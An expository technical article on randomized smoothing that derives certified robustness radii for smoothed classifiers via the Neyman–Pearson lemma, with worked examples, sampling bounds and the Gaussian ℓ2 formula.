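# Neyman–Pearson certificates for randomized smoothing under arbitrary additive noise

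## Smoothed classifiers and what a certificate promises

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It needs only an existing classifier, such as a neural network that labels photographs. The method runs this classifier on many copies of an input, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common label. We can use that label's frequency to compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the answer. The distance and its proof together form a certificate.

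Someone who wants an image classifier to fail can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to see that makes the classifier return a wrong class. Many training methods have resisted such attacks in experiments, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certified defence relies instead on a proof that no attack below a given size can succeed. Many certified defences analyse a network layer by layer or restrict its architecture, whereas smoothing requires only the ability to run the classifier.

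### From a base classifier to a smoothed one

Call the original model the base classifier, f. It returns a class for every input x, where x is a list of d real numbers such as pixel values. The theory assumes nothing else about f, which may be a large network, a chain of several models or a black box behind an interface. Now choose a probability density q on the same d-dimensional space and draw a noise vector ε from it. The smoothed classifier g is the rule

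g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Cohen and colleagues worked with Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) defined the smoothed classifier for an arbitrary noise distribution. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability of the winning class. The runner-up probability, p_B, is an upper bound on the probability of every other class.

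The base classifier divides the input space into one region for each class, and the noise forms a cloud centred on x that puts some probability on each region. If an adversary adds a shift δ to the input, the cloud moves by δ but the regions stay where they are. For suitable noise, clouds with nearby centres overlap heavily, so the probability of any region, whatever its shape, can change only a little. The robustness comes from this overlap, which depends on q and δ but not on f.

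The base classifier f still has to classify noisy inputs well, because the noise is usually much larger than the perturbations it guards against. In high dimensions, noisy images hardly resemble any clean image in the training set, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. The guarantee holds however one trains f, but a network that classifies noisy inputs poorly will have a low p_A, and therefore a small certified radius or none.

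### What the guarantee covers

Whether a shift is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the shift's entries, the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a shift of ℓ2 length 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. These two shifts have nearly the same ℓ2 length, but their ℓ1 lengths are 1 and about 31, and their ℓ∞ lengths are 1 and about 0.03. A certificate is therefore always stated for a particular norm, and a radius that is large in that norm may give only a weak guarantee in another.

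A certified radius at x is a length R such that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every shift δ shorter than R in the stated norm. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the network's weights and has unlimited computing power. It also covers inputs that someone has already altered. If the certified radius at the altered input exceeds the size of the alteration, the smoothed classifier gives the altered and original inputs the same class.

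A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a base classifier that labels every picture a cat has p_A = 1 everywhere, so its smoothed version is perfectly robust but wrong on most pictures. The certificate also doesn't apply to the base classifier when it is queried without noise. Shifts longer than R fall outside the guarantee and may or may not change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

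To account for correctness, researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of a labelled test set on which the smoothed classifier returns the right class with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues smoothed a network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. Its certified accuracy was 57% at radius 0, 46% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. It dropped suddenly to zero at 2.0 because of how one estimates p_A.

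### Estimating the top-class probability

We cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by sampling. The standard procedure, due to Cohen and colleagues, first runs the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies of the input, typically 100, and picks the most frequent class. It then draws a much larger fresh sample, typically n = 100,000, and counts the number of copies, k, that receive that class. The second sample must be fresh because the chosen class may have led the first sample partly by luck, so a bound computed from the same draws could be too high.

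The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) converts the count into a lower bound on p_A. The bound is the success rate p at which n independent trials would produce k or more successes with probability α, a chosen failure probability that is usually 0.001. At any lower rate, the probability of a count that high would be below α. In closed form, the bound is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and it is zero when k = 0. The bound is about 0.989 if 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, but only about 0.976 if 990 of 1,000 agree. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that simpler approximate intervals can overestimate when probabilities are extreme or samples are small. An overestimate of p_A makes the radius too large.

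When the bound is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains. Abstention also guards against a wrong guess in the first step. A class that is not the true winner has probability at most 1/2, so its bound can exceed 1/2 only if the Clopper–Pearson bound has failed, which happens with probability at most α. So 100 samples suffice for the guess. In practice, p_A in the radius formulas means the lower bound. With probability at least 1 − α over the sampling, the procedure either abstains or returns a class and a radius for which the guarantee holds.

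A published certified accuracy may therefore include a few false certificates. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns the reported accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy, but most papers leave it out. For 500 test images, with α and the correction's own failure probability both set to 0.001, the correction subtracts about one percentage point.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the lower bound for p_A. If all n copies agree, which has probability pⁿ under a success rate p, the lower bound is the p that solves pⁿ = α, namely α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this ceiling is 0.99993, even when the base classifier returns one class everywhere. With 1,000 samples it is 0.9931. The effect on the certified radius depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but with 100,000 samples the ceiling limits it to about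 3.8 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.5 that is an ℓ2 radius of 1.9, which explains the zero certified accuracy at radius 2.0 on ImageNet.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly more conservative than necessary. As Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, n samples allow only n + 1 possible bounds, so the true failure rate is below α for most values of p_A and zero for values above the ceiling. He draws one extra random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, which brings the failure rate to exactly α. He proves that no other valid interval is tighter. The gain near the ceiling is small. With 100,000 unanimous samples and W = 1/2, the bound rises from 0.999931 to 0.999938. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes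 (fingerprints for recognising copies of an image), still uses the two-step procedure with the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound.

The certificate covers the exact smoothed classifier, but a deployed system has to estimate its everyday predictions by sampling too. Cohen and colleagues do this with a separate routine that takes much less compute than certification and abstains when the samples don't clearly favor one of the two leading classes. An adversary can exploit this with a shift slightly shorter than R that lowers the top class's probability to just over 1/2. The exact prediction stays the same, as the certificate guarantees, but the routine will often abstain, which the certificate does not rule out.

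### What certification costs

Running a large network a hundred thousand times to certify one input is slow. On a single 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, at that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples.

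Users often want to know only whether an input is robust at one given radius. A few hundred samples may be enough to decide this, without weakening the guarantee. However, computing a Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch and stopping when the result looks good is not valid, since each check adds another chance of error. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals updated after every sample that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − α, so stopping early is safe. In one version, for each candidate value p, an imaginary gambler bets on the outcomes at odds that would be fair if p were the true value, and the method discards p once the gambler's capital has grown by a factor of 1/α. On CIFAR-10, deciding robustness at a given radius this way took roughly 500 to 3,900 samples on average, depending on the radius and the trained model.

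Two papers from 2026 go further and give up part of the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p_A from the clean input in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin set on held-out data. On four image benchmarks, certified accuracy at radius zero was within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained with 10,000 samples per input. The method recovers the computation spent on preparation after some 50,000 to 100,000 queries, or about 200,000 when compared with methods that already stop sampling early. But the main comparison allows all methods a failure probability of 0.25, far above the customary 0.001, and the new guarantee holds only if future inputs resemble the held-out ones.

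Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed proxy certificates, which approve an input if the base classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a few hundred unlabelled examples, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an adversary has flipped their prediction. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing used 50 passes for the label and 1,950 for the certificate, and certified 70.1% of inputs. The proxy needed only one pass after the label, which cut the total from 2,000 to 51, and approved 56.1%. It fell further behind at radius 0.5, where it approved 29.0% and ordinary smoothing certified 54.7%.

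The proxy can also act as a filter, with the full certificate as a fallback for inputs the proxy rejects. This arrangement approved 72.4% of inputs and ran about 2.4 times faster than ordinary smoothing. The extra 2.3% it approved, compared with the full certificate alone, are inputs that the proxy accepted and the full certificate would have rejected.

An ordinary certificate can fail only through bad luck in the sampling, and the 0.1% limit applies to every input separately. The proxy's 5% error rate, however, is an average over inputs, so its errors can cluster. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may be higher in rare classes. That may be acceptable for auditing a large dataset or for deciding which inputs deserve the more computationally intensive check, but it is a weak defence against someone who can choose which picture to attack.

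### One probability in place of two

The smoothed prediction does not change under a shift as long as the top class remains more probable than every other class, so in principle a certificate should use both p_A and p_B. Yang and colleagues observe that most implementations set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining probability belonged to a single class. This is always valid, and it requires only one estimate, which can use all of α. Cohen and colleagues also found it reasonably tight, because the probability outside the top class tends to go to one runner-up.

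The shortcut fails when strong noise spreads the votes over many classes. If the top class has 45% and no other class has more than 10%, the prediction is clearly stable to some degree, but p_A alone yields no certificate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with heavy noise, Voráček raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 by bounding p_B separately.

Researchers disagree about how to divide α between the bounds. Voráček splits it between two, one for the top class and one for the most frequent rival. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, call a split into halves an error, give a numerical counterexample and divide α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Because such a small share of α loosens each bound, they group rare classes together, which usually leaves three to five groups. The disagreement seems to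 come from how the top class is picked. If a separate sample picks it, two bounds are enough, because the most frequent rival in the count has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound also covers the true runner-up. If the same sample both picks the top class and bounds it, splitting α in half is no longer enough.

With 1 − p_A in place of p_B, the top class is safe as long as its probability stays above 1/2. Certification then means finding how far the input can move, given only p_A and q, before that probability could fall to 1/2 for some base classifier that fits the known p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best possible statistical test, identifies the least favourable such classifier for any noise with a density.

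## The worst case for any noise density

For a fixed input x, noise density q and shift δ, the worst-case classifier is the one that, among all classifiers matching the known p_A, loses the most probability for the top class after the shift. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) posed the search for this classifier as an optimization problem and solved it for a broad range of noise distributions, including noise on discrete data.

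### An optimization over all classifiers

Let h(z) be the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on the noisy copy x + z. For an ordinary network h(z) is either 0 or 1, and values in between cover classifiers that make random choices of their own. At the original input, the noise value z has density q(z). At the shifted input, a noisy copy x + δ + ε equals x + z with z = δ + ε, and this z has density q(z − δ). The top class therefore has these probabilities:

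at x: ∫ h(z) q(z) dz = p_A

at x + δ: ∫ h(z) q(z − δ) dz

The worst case, written L(p_A, δ), is the smallest probability at x + δ over all functions h that take values between 0 and 1 and give probability p_A at x. If L(p_A, δ) exceeds 1/2, every base classifier with this p_A keeps its majority at x + δ, so we can certify the shift.

L does not depend on the input or the network. As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, any two classifiers with the same smoothed value at x have the same worst-case bound, so one calculation for a given noise and shift applies to every input and every model. Some certificates bound the minimum using f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, but this bound is generally looser, as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) reports.

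### Filling noise values in order of their ratio

Assigning a noise value z to the top class adds q(z) to that class's probability at x, which must total p_A, and q(z − δ) to its probability at x + δ, which the worst case keeps as small as possible. The likelihood ratio q(z − δ)/q(z) is the probability added at x + δ per unit of probability added at x. Sorting the noise values by this ratio and assigning them to the top class in increasing order, until their total probability under q reaches p_A, gives the minimum. The remaining values go to other classes.

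The result is a threshold rule. For some number κ, the worst-case classifier h* has

h*(z) = 1 where q(z − δ) < κ q(z),

h*(z) = 0 where q(z − δ) > κ q(z),

and, where the two sides are equal, whatever fraction brings the total to exactly p_A. For Gaussian noise the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary and returns the top class on one side of it.

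As a small example of the calculation, let the noise be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and let the adversary shift the input by 1. The noise is discrete, so sums replace the integrals.

| Noise value z | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at x | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability at x + 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | ∞ |

Suppose p_A = 0.9. The values −1 and 0 have the lowest ratios and account for 0.75 of this probability. The remaining 0.15 comes from the value 1, where the ratio is 2. After the shift, the top class has probability 0 from the value −1, 0.25 from the value 0, and 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 from the value 1. The total is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so we can certify the shift. With p_A = 0.85, only 0.10 comes from the value 1 and the total is 0.45, so we cannot certify it. The threshold is the p_A that solves 0.25 + 2(p_A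 − 0.75) = 0.5, which is 0.875.

### Why no classifier does worse

The proof that this greedy filling is optimal takes a few lines. Let h be any other function that gives the top class a probability of at least p_A at x, and consider the product

(h(z) − h*(z)) · (q(z − δ) − κ q(z)).

It is never negative. Where the ratio is below κ, the right-hand factor is negative, and since h* = 1 there, h − h* is zero or negative too. Where the ratio is above κ, the right-hand factor is positive and h* = 0, so h − h* is zero or positive. Where the ratio equals κ, the product is zero. Integrating over all z and rearranging gives

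∫ h(z) q(z − δ) dz − ∫ h*(z) q(z − δ) dz ≥ κ ( ∫ h(z) q(z) dz − p_A ) ≥ 0.

So h gives the top class at least as much probability at x + δ as h* does. The proof requires only that q is a density. Cohen and colleagues state the lemma for any pair of densities, whether or not one is a shifted copy of the other. The bound also holds when h's top-class probability at x exceeds p_A, so we can replace the unknown true probability with a lower confidence bound.

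Neyman and Pearson proved their lemma for hypothesis testing, where a statistician sees one sample and has to decide which of two known distributions produced it. A false alarm, reporting the alternative when the null hypothesis is true, is the more serious mistake, so the statistician caps its rate and then looks for the test that detects the alternative most often. The lemma shows that this test reports the alternative where the likelihood ratio is highest. Each part of this testing problem corresponds to a part of the worst-case problem.

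| Hypothesis testing | Certification |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The noisy copy comes from x |
| Alternative hypothesis | The noisy copy comes from x + δ |
| The test reports the alternative | The base classifier returns a class other than the top one |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − p_A |
| Power (rate of correct detection) | Probability of the other classes at x + δ |
| Most powerful test | Worst-case classifier |

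We can therefore certify a shift exactly when the best test with false-alarm rate 1 − p_A detects that shift less than half the time. In the example with p_A = 0.9, this test reports a shift whenever the value is 2 and 40% of the time when the value is 1. Its false-alarm rate is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and its power is 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45. The same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections defines f-differential privacy, a measure of how much a randomized computation reveals about its data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) restates the lemma in those terms.

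### Ties, zeros and infinities

In the example, the filling stopped partway through the value 1. This can happen whenever a ratio level set, the set of noise values that share one ratio, has positive probability. The threshold κ alone then doesn't determine the worst-case classifier, because including the whole level set would overshoot p_A and excluding it would fall short. The problem never arises with Gaussian noise, since each ratio level set is a plane of probability zero. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) assumes in its version of the lemma that every ratio level set has probability zero.

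Lee and colleagues treat the general case with finitely many ratio regions. Within one region, they replace h by its average, weighted by q. This changes neither the probability at x nor the probability at x + δ, because the two densities are proportional there. A search over all functions thus becomes a search for one number between 0 and 1 per region. Let the regions have probabilities r₁, r₂, … at x and ratios κ₁ ≤ κ₂ ≤ …, and let region m be the one in which the running total first reaches p_A. Then

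L(p_A, δ) = κ₁r₁ + … + κₘ₋₁rₘ₋₁ + κₘ (p_A − r₁ − … − rₘ₋₁).

It doesn't matter which part of region m the top class receives, because the likelihood ratio is the same throughout the region. Lee and colleagues use the inverse ratio and fill from the highest value down, which gives the same order of regions. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) write the same problem as a linear program and trace the discrete lemma to a 1950 paper by Tocher.

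*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the discrete problem as a fractional knapsack, where a packer chooses among items that have different weights and values and can be cut into pieces. Taking items in order of value per unit of weight is optimal. Here the items are noise values. If items cannot be cut, this greedy order can fail and the problem becomes a 0–1 knapsack, which Chen and colleagues solve by dynamic programming. The 0–1 version applies when the base classifier is deterministic, and it can give a better certificate.

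With the three-value noise, a deterministic base classifier must give each of the values −1, 0 and 1 wholly to the top class or wholly to another. Its p_A can only be a multiple of 1/4, so any p_A above 0.75 must be 1. The top class then keeps 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 after the shift, and the threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.75. This improvement disappears if we spread each noise value evenly over an interval of length 1 around it. The ratios stay the same, but a deterministic classifier can now place its boundary inside an interval, and the threshold is again 0.875. So when the noise has a density, allowing a classifier to split noise values between classes does not raise the threshold.

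A ratio of 0 belongs to noise values that can occur at x but not at x + δ. The worst-case classifier assigns these to the top class first, because they count toward p_A without adding to the top class's probability at x + δ. If their total probability is at least p_A, L is zero. A ratio of infinity belongs to values that can occur only at x + δ. The worst-case classifier never assigns these to the top class, because they contribute nothing to p_A. L can therefore be less than 1 even when p_A = 1, and in the example it is 0.75. Values with probability zero at both inputs have no effect, so we can assign them any ratio. Noise with bounded support always has both zero and infinite ratios, while Gaussian noise has neither.

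Lee and colleagues also show that L is continuous in p_A and never decreases as p_A grows, so we can compute the value of p_A at which L reaches 1/2 once, then compare each input's p_A with that threshold instead of computing L every time. They computed this threshold for an adversary who may change a limited number of entries in an image by any amount. Their noise keeps each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different level chosen at random. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how many entries of the noisy image differ from the original and how many differ from the altered image, so there are at most (d + 1)² regions.

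For ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 colour values each, computing one threshold took about four days. Lee and colleagues used exact integer arithmetic because rounding errors could have invalidated the certificate. The threshold then applied to any network with inputs of that size. When the adversary could change one colour value, certified accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 37.2% for a certificate from Gaussian noise.

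### The growth function

It is often easier to follow the classes that gain probability than the one that loses it. Yang and colleagues define the growth function G(p, δ) as the largest probability that a region of probability p can have after the noise shifts by δ:

G(p, δ) = sup { P(ε + δ ∈ U) : P(ε ∈ U) = p }.

Here U ranges over regions of noise values. The lemma solves this problem with the filling order reversed, so U consists of the values with the highest ratios. All classes other than the top one together occupy a region of probability 1 − p_A, and therefore

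L(p_A, δ) = 1 − G(1 − p_A, δ).

We can certify the shift when G(1 − p_A, δ) < 1/2.

The growth function is nondecreasing and concave in p, and its slope at each point is the likelihood ratio of the region the filling has reached. In the three-value example, again allowing fractions, it starts at G(0, 1) = 0.25, because a region containing only the value 2 has probability zero at x and 0.25 after the shift. It rises with slope 2 to 0.75 at p = 0.25, then with slope 1/2 to 1 at p = 0.75, and stays there. It reaches 1/2 at p = 0.125, which again gives the threshold p_A = 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. A steep start is bad for certification because a rival class with little probability at x can become large after a small shift.

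### One shift and a whole ball

Everything so far concerns a single shift, but a certified radius covers every shift shorter than it. The radius is the greatest length below which L stays above 1/2 for every shift, so at each length we need the smallest value of L over all directions. Lee and colleagues call the bound for one shift a point-wise certificate and the guarantee for a ball a regional one. Each shift in the ball has a worst-case classifier, but in general no single classifier is worst for all of them.

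Yang and colleagues warn that calculating along one direction gives only an upper bound on the radius. If L falls to 1/2 at length 3 in that direction, the radius is at most 3, but L may reach 1/2 at a shorter length in another direction. Checking one direction is enough when symmetry makes all directions equivalent, as for noise with spherical density level sets and shifts measured in the ℓ2 norm, or when a proof identifies the worst direction.

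Uniform noise is a simple example because its likelihood ratio takes only three values. The ratio of the shifted density to the original is 0 where only the original support lies, 1 where the two supports overlap, and infinity where only the shifted support lies. The worst-case classifier assigns the top class to the region with ratio 0 first. So L equals p_A minus the fraction of the original support outside the overlap, or zero if that difference is negative.

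If the noise is uniform on a rectangle 2 units wide and 20 units tall, an upward shift of length r removes a fraction r/20 of the rectangle from the overlap. With p_A = 0.9, L then exceeds 1/2 for all r below 8. A sideways shift removes r/2, so the limit is 0.8. Testing only upward shifts would therefore overstate the radius tenfold. Testing both axes would still slightly overstate the ℓ2 radius, because a shift of length 0.799 tilted about three degrees upward from horizontal loses slightly more overlap than a purely sideways one and already brings L below 1/2.

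A longer shift can also be easier to certify than a shorter one in the same direction. Let the noise be uniform on the ten intervals [0, 1], [2, 3], …, [18, 19], separated by gaps of length 1. A shift of 2 moves each interval onto the next, so nine of the ten shifted intervals coincide with original ones. Then L = p_A − 0.1, and we can certify the shift whenever p_A exceeds 0.6. A shift of 1 moves every interval into a gap, so there is no overlap, L is zero, and we can't certify the shift even with p_A = 1.

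With p_A = 0.9, we can certify shifts to the right that are below 0.4, between about 1.67 and 2.33, or in two narrower bands around 4 and 6. The certified radius is only 0.4. *UniCR* (2022), a framework for certification with any continuous noise, describes the certifiable shifts as a region in the space of all shifts, and the radius as the smallest norm of any point on that region's boundary. A numerical search that tests a few lengths and assumes every shorter shift is certifiable would be wrong for this noise. Relying on such a search requires a proof that L never rises again as the shift grows.

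### Why the bound is tight

If a shift δ fails the test, so that L(p_A, δ) is 1/2 or less, we can construct a base classifier that makes certifying δ invalid. It returns the top class on the noise values that h* selects and one fixed rival class everywhere else, splitting the last ratio level set if necessary. At x, the top class has probability exactly p_A. At x + δ, it has probability L(p_A, δ), so the rival has at least 1/2 and wins or ties. No method that uses only p_A can rule out this classifier, so none can validly certify δ.

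The same argument applies to the radius, which is the largest length at which all shifts pass. Any larger radius would include shifts that fail, and for each of these there is a classifier that fits the data. The radius is therefore tight in Schuchardt and Günnemann's sense, meaning that it is the best obtainable from the prediction probability alone. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds that this probability is measured under a single noise distribution.

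Tightness assumes that we know nothing about the base classifier beyond p_A. Knowing more may rule out the worst-case classifier and enlarge the radius. Schuchardt and Günnemann study classifiers of point clouds, such as laser scans, whose prediction does not change when all the points move together. The ordinary certificate counts such a movement against the radius, although it cannot change the prediction. They required the worst-case classifier to have the same invariance, which could make the guarantee much stronger.

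Probabilities under additional noises also help. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, use a generalized form of the lemma for this case. Suppose we know the top-class probability at x under several noise densities q₁, …, qₙ, while smoothing still uses q. The worst-case classifier then returns the top class where

q(z − δ) ≤ κ₁q₁(z) + … + κₙqₙ(z),

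with the numbers κ₁, …, κₙ chosen to match the known probabilities. They prove that enough noises bring the certificate as close as desired to the true worst case for the classifier at hand. However, the number of noises in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension of the input.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates how pessimistic a tight certificate can be for a real model. They smoothed a small network for black-and-white images of handwritten digits and compared the certificate with a search through every possible attack. With one changed pixel, the certificate covered 92.1% of the test images, and the search showed that 95.4% were robust and correctly classified. With two changed pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. The certificate could not cover the additional images in the two-pixel case because a different classifier with the same values of p_A could have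 failed on them.

### Adding the runner-up

A bound p_B on the probability of every other class is further knowledge of this kind. The lemma then applies twice. The top class keeps at least L(p_A, δ) after the shift, and no rival can grow beyond G(p_B, δ). The prediction is stable if

L(p_A, δ) > G(p_B, δ).

Cohen and colleagues gave this argument for Gaussian noise, and *UniCR* states the corresponding conditions for any continuous noise. If we have a separate estimate for each rival, we can compute an upper bound for each and compare the largest with the top class's lower bound, as *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* does. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A turns the condition back into L(p_A, δ) > 1/2.

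In the three-value example, p_A = 0.85 was too low to certify a shift of 1, because the top class might keep a probability of only 0.45. Suppose we also know that no other class has a probability above 0.05. A rival class can then include the value 2, which adds 0.25 after the shift, and a part of the value 1 that has probability 0.05 before the shift and 0.10 after it. Its total after the shift is at most 0.35, which is below 0.45, so we can certify the shift. A rival could tie with the top class only if the bound p_B were at least 0.10.

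This version is also tight if p_A + p_B is at most 1. In the worst case, the top class occupies the noise values with the lowest ratios and the rival those with the highest. These two regions don't overlap under this condition, so one classifier can be the worst case for both classes at once, provided there are enough other classes to share the values in between without any of them having probability above p_B. We can always assume the condition holds, because if p_A + p_B exceeded 1, we could lower p_B to 1 − p_A and get a better certificate.

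### Inputs that are part continuous and part discrete

Some models take continuous and discrete data together, such as an image and a written prompt. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, solve the worst case for an adversary who alters both parts at once. They start from the fractional knapsack of Chen and colleagues. They apply random replacements to the discrete part and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the continuous part, so the likelihood ratio of the whole input is the product of the ratios for the two parts.

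Certifying changes to each part of an input separately does not certify changes to both at once. Suppose an input consists of one yes-or-no feature and one number. The noise flips the feature with probability 1/4 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the number, and p_A is 0.9. If the adversary only flips the feature, the top class keeps a probability of at least 0.70. If the adversary only moves the number by 1.2, it keeps at least 0.53. We can certify each change on its own, but if the adversary makes both, the probability can fall to about 0.36. The worst-case classifier ranks noisy inputs by the product of the two likelihood ratios, so its boundary in the number depends on the value of the feature, and no pair of separate thresholds can reproduce it.

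The calculation for the joint change is nevertheless simple. The Gaussian part removes the ties that complicate purely discrete problems, since for any nonzero shift r of the continuous part the product of the ratios takes each given value with probability zero. Exactly one threshold t therefore uses up the budget p_A. Write P(u) for the probability that noise turns the original discrete part into u, γ(u) for the likelihood ratio of u, and Φ for the standard normal distribution function. The threshold solves

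Σ P(u) Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(log t − log γ(u)) ) = p_A,

where the sum runs over all discrete outcomes u. The left side rises continuously with t, so a simple numerical search finds the solution. To obtain the worst-case probability, replace P(u) with its value for the altered discrete part and subtract r/σ inside Φ.

Delattre and colleagues prove that this probability never rises as r grows, so it is enough to check the largest continuous shift allowed. The discrete alterations have no such ordering, so finding the worst case requires taking the minimum over all permitted ones, either by trying them all or by using symmetries of the noise. In the small example, the certificate holds for shifts in the number of up to about 0.68 if the adversary flips the feature, and up to 1.28 if not.

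One test of the method used a filter that flags unsafe combinations of images and text, on memes in which neither part was unsafe alone. On average, the joint certificate covered an image shift of ℓ2 length 3.76 together with one added word fragment, compared with 3.99 for the image alone. When the adversary could instead replace fragments anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covered an average of 0.33 replacements, compared with 1.02 for a text-only certificate.

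These radii are not comparable with those of a majority vote, because the certificate required only that the probability of the answer "unsafe" stay above 0.000046, rather than 1/2. An input just above that level would trigger the filter on about one noisy copy in 22,000, and the experiments drew 10,000 copies per input. The guarantee holds at any threshold, but a deployed filter would need far more samples to detect such an input reliably.

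## Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 radius

Gaussian noise adds an independent normal random number with mean 0 and variance σ² to each coordinate of the input. It is the standard choice for shifts measured in the ℓ2 norm, and its worst case gives a one-line formula for the certified radius.

### From the likelihood ratio to the radius

The density q(z) is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)), where ‖z‖₂ is the Euclidean length of z. Dividing the shifted density by the original one gives

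q(z − δ)/q(z) = exp( (‖z‖₂² − ‖z − δ‖₂²)/(2σ²) ) = exp( δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·z is the dot product of the two vectors. The squared terms in z cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio is linear in z. Each ratio level set is therefore a plane perpendicular to δ, and the ratio rises in the direction of δ.

The worst-case classifier assigns the top class to the noise values with the lowest ratios, which form a half-space (the region on one side of a plane). It assigns the other classes to the opposite half-space, which lies in the direction of the adversary's perturbation.

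To find the position of the plane, we need only the component of the noise along δ, which is δ·z/‖δ‖₂. This component is a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. The top class has probability p_A at x if it receives all noise values whose component along δ is at most σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The shift raises the mean of this component from 0 to ‖δ‖₂ and leaves the plane where it is, so the top class keeps the probability

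L(p_A, δ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when the argument of Φ is positive, so the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1, the worst-case boundary lies Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 from the input, so the certified radius is 1.28. A shift of length 1 leaves the top class a probability of at least Φ(0.28) = 0.61, but a shift of length 2 could reduce it to 0.24.

For a fixed p_A, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise usually lowers p_A. For example, the radius is 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99. Doubling σ to 1 increases the radius only if p_A stays above 0.88.

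If we also have a bound p_B on every other class, the worst rival occupies the half-space farthest in the direction of δ. Its probability after the shift is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is the growth function for Gaussian noise. The top class stays ahead of this rival for all shifts shorter than

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Setting p_B = 1 − p_A recovers the first formula, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). In the earlier example, where the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.58σ.

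The sampling ceiling of α^(1/n) on p_A also limits the radius. With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous samples.

### Why the certified set is a ball

The worst-case probability depends only on the Euclidean length of δ and decreases as that length grows. A shift therefore passes the test exactly when it is shorter than R, so the certifiable shifts form an ℓ2 ball. Because the bound is tight, we cannot extend the guarantee beyond the ball in any direction without knowing more about the base classifier.

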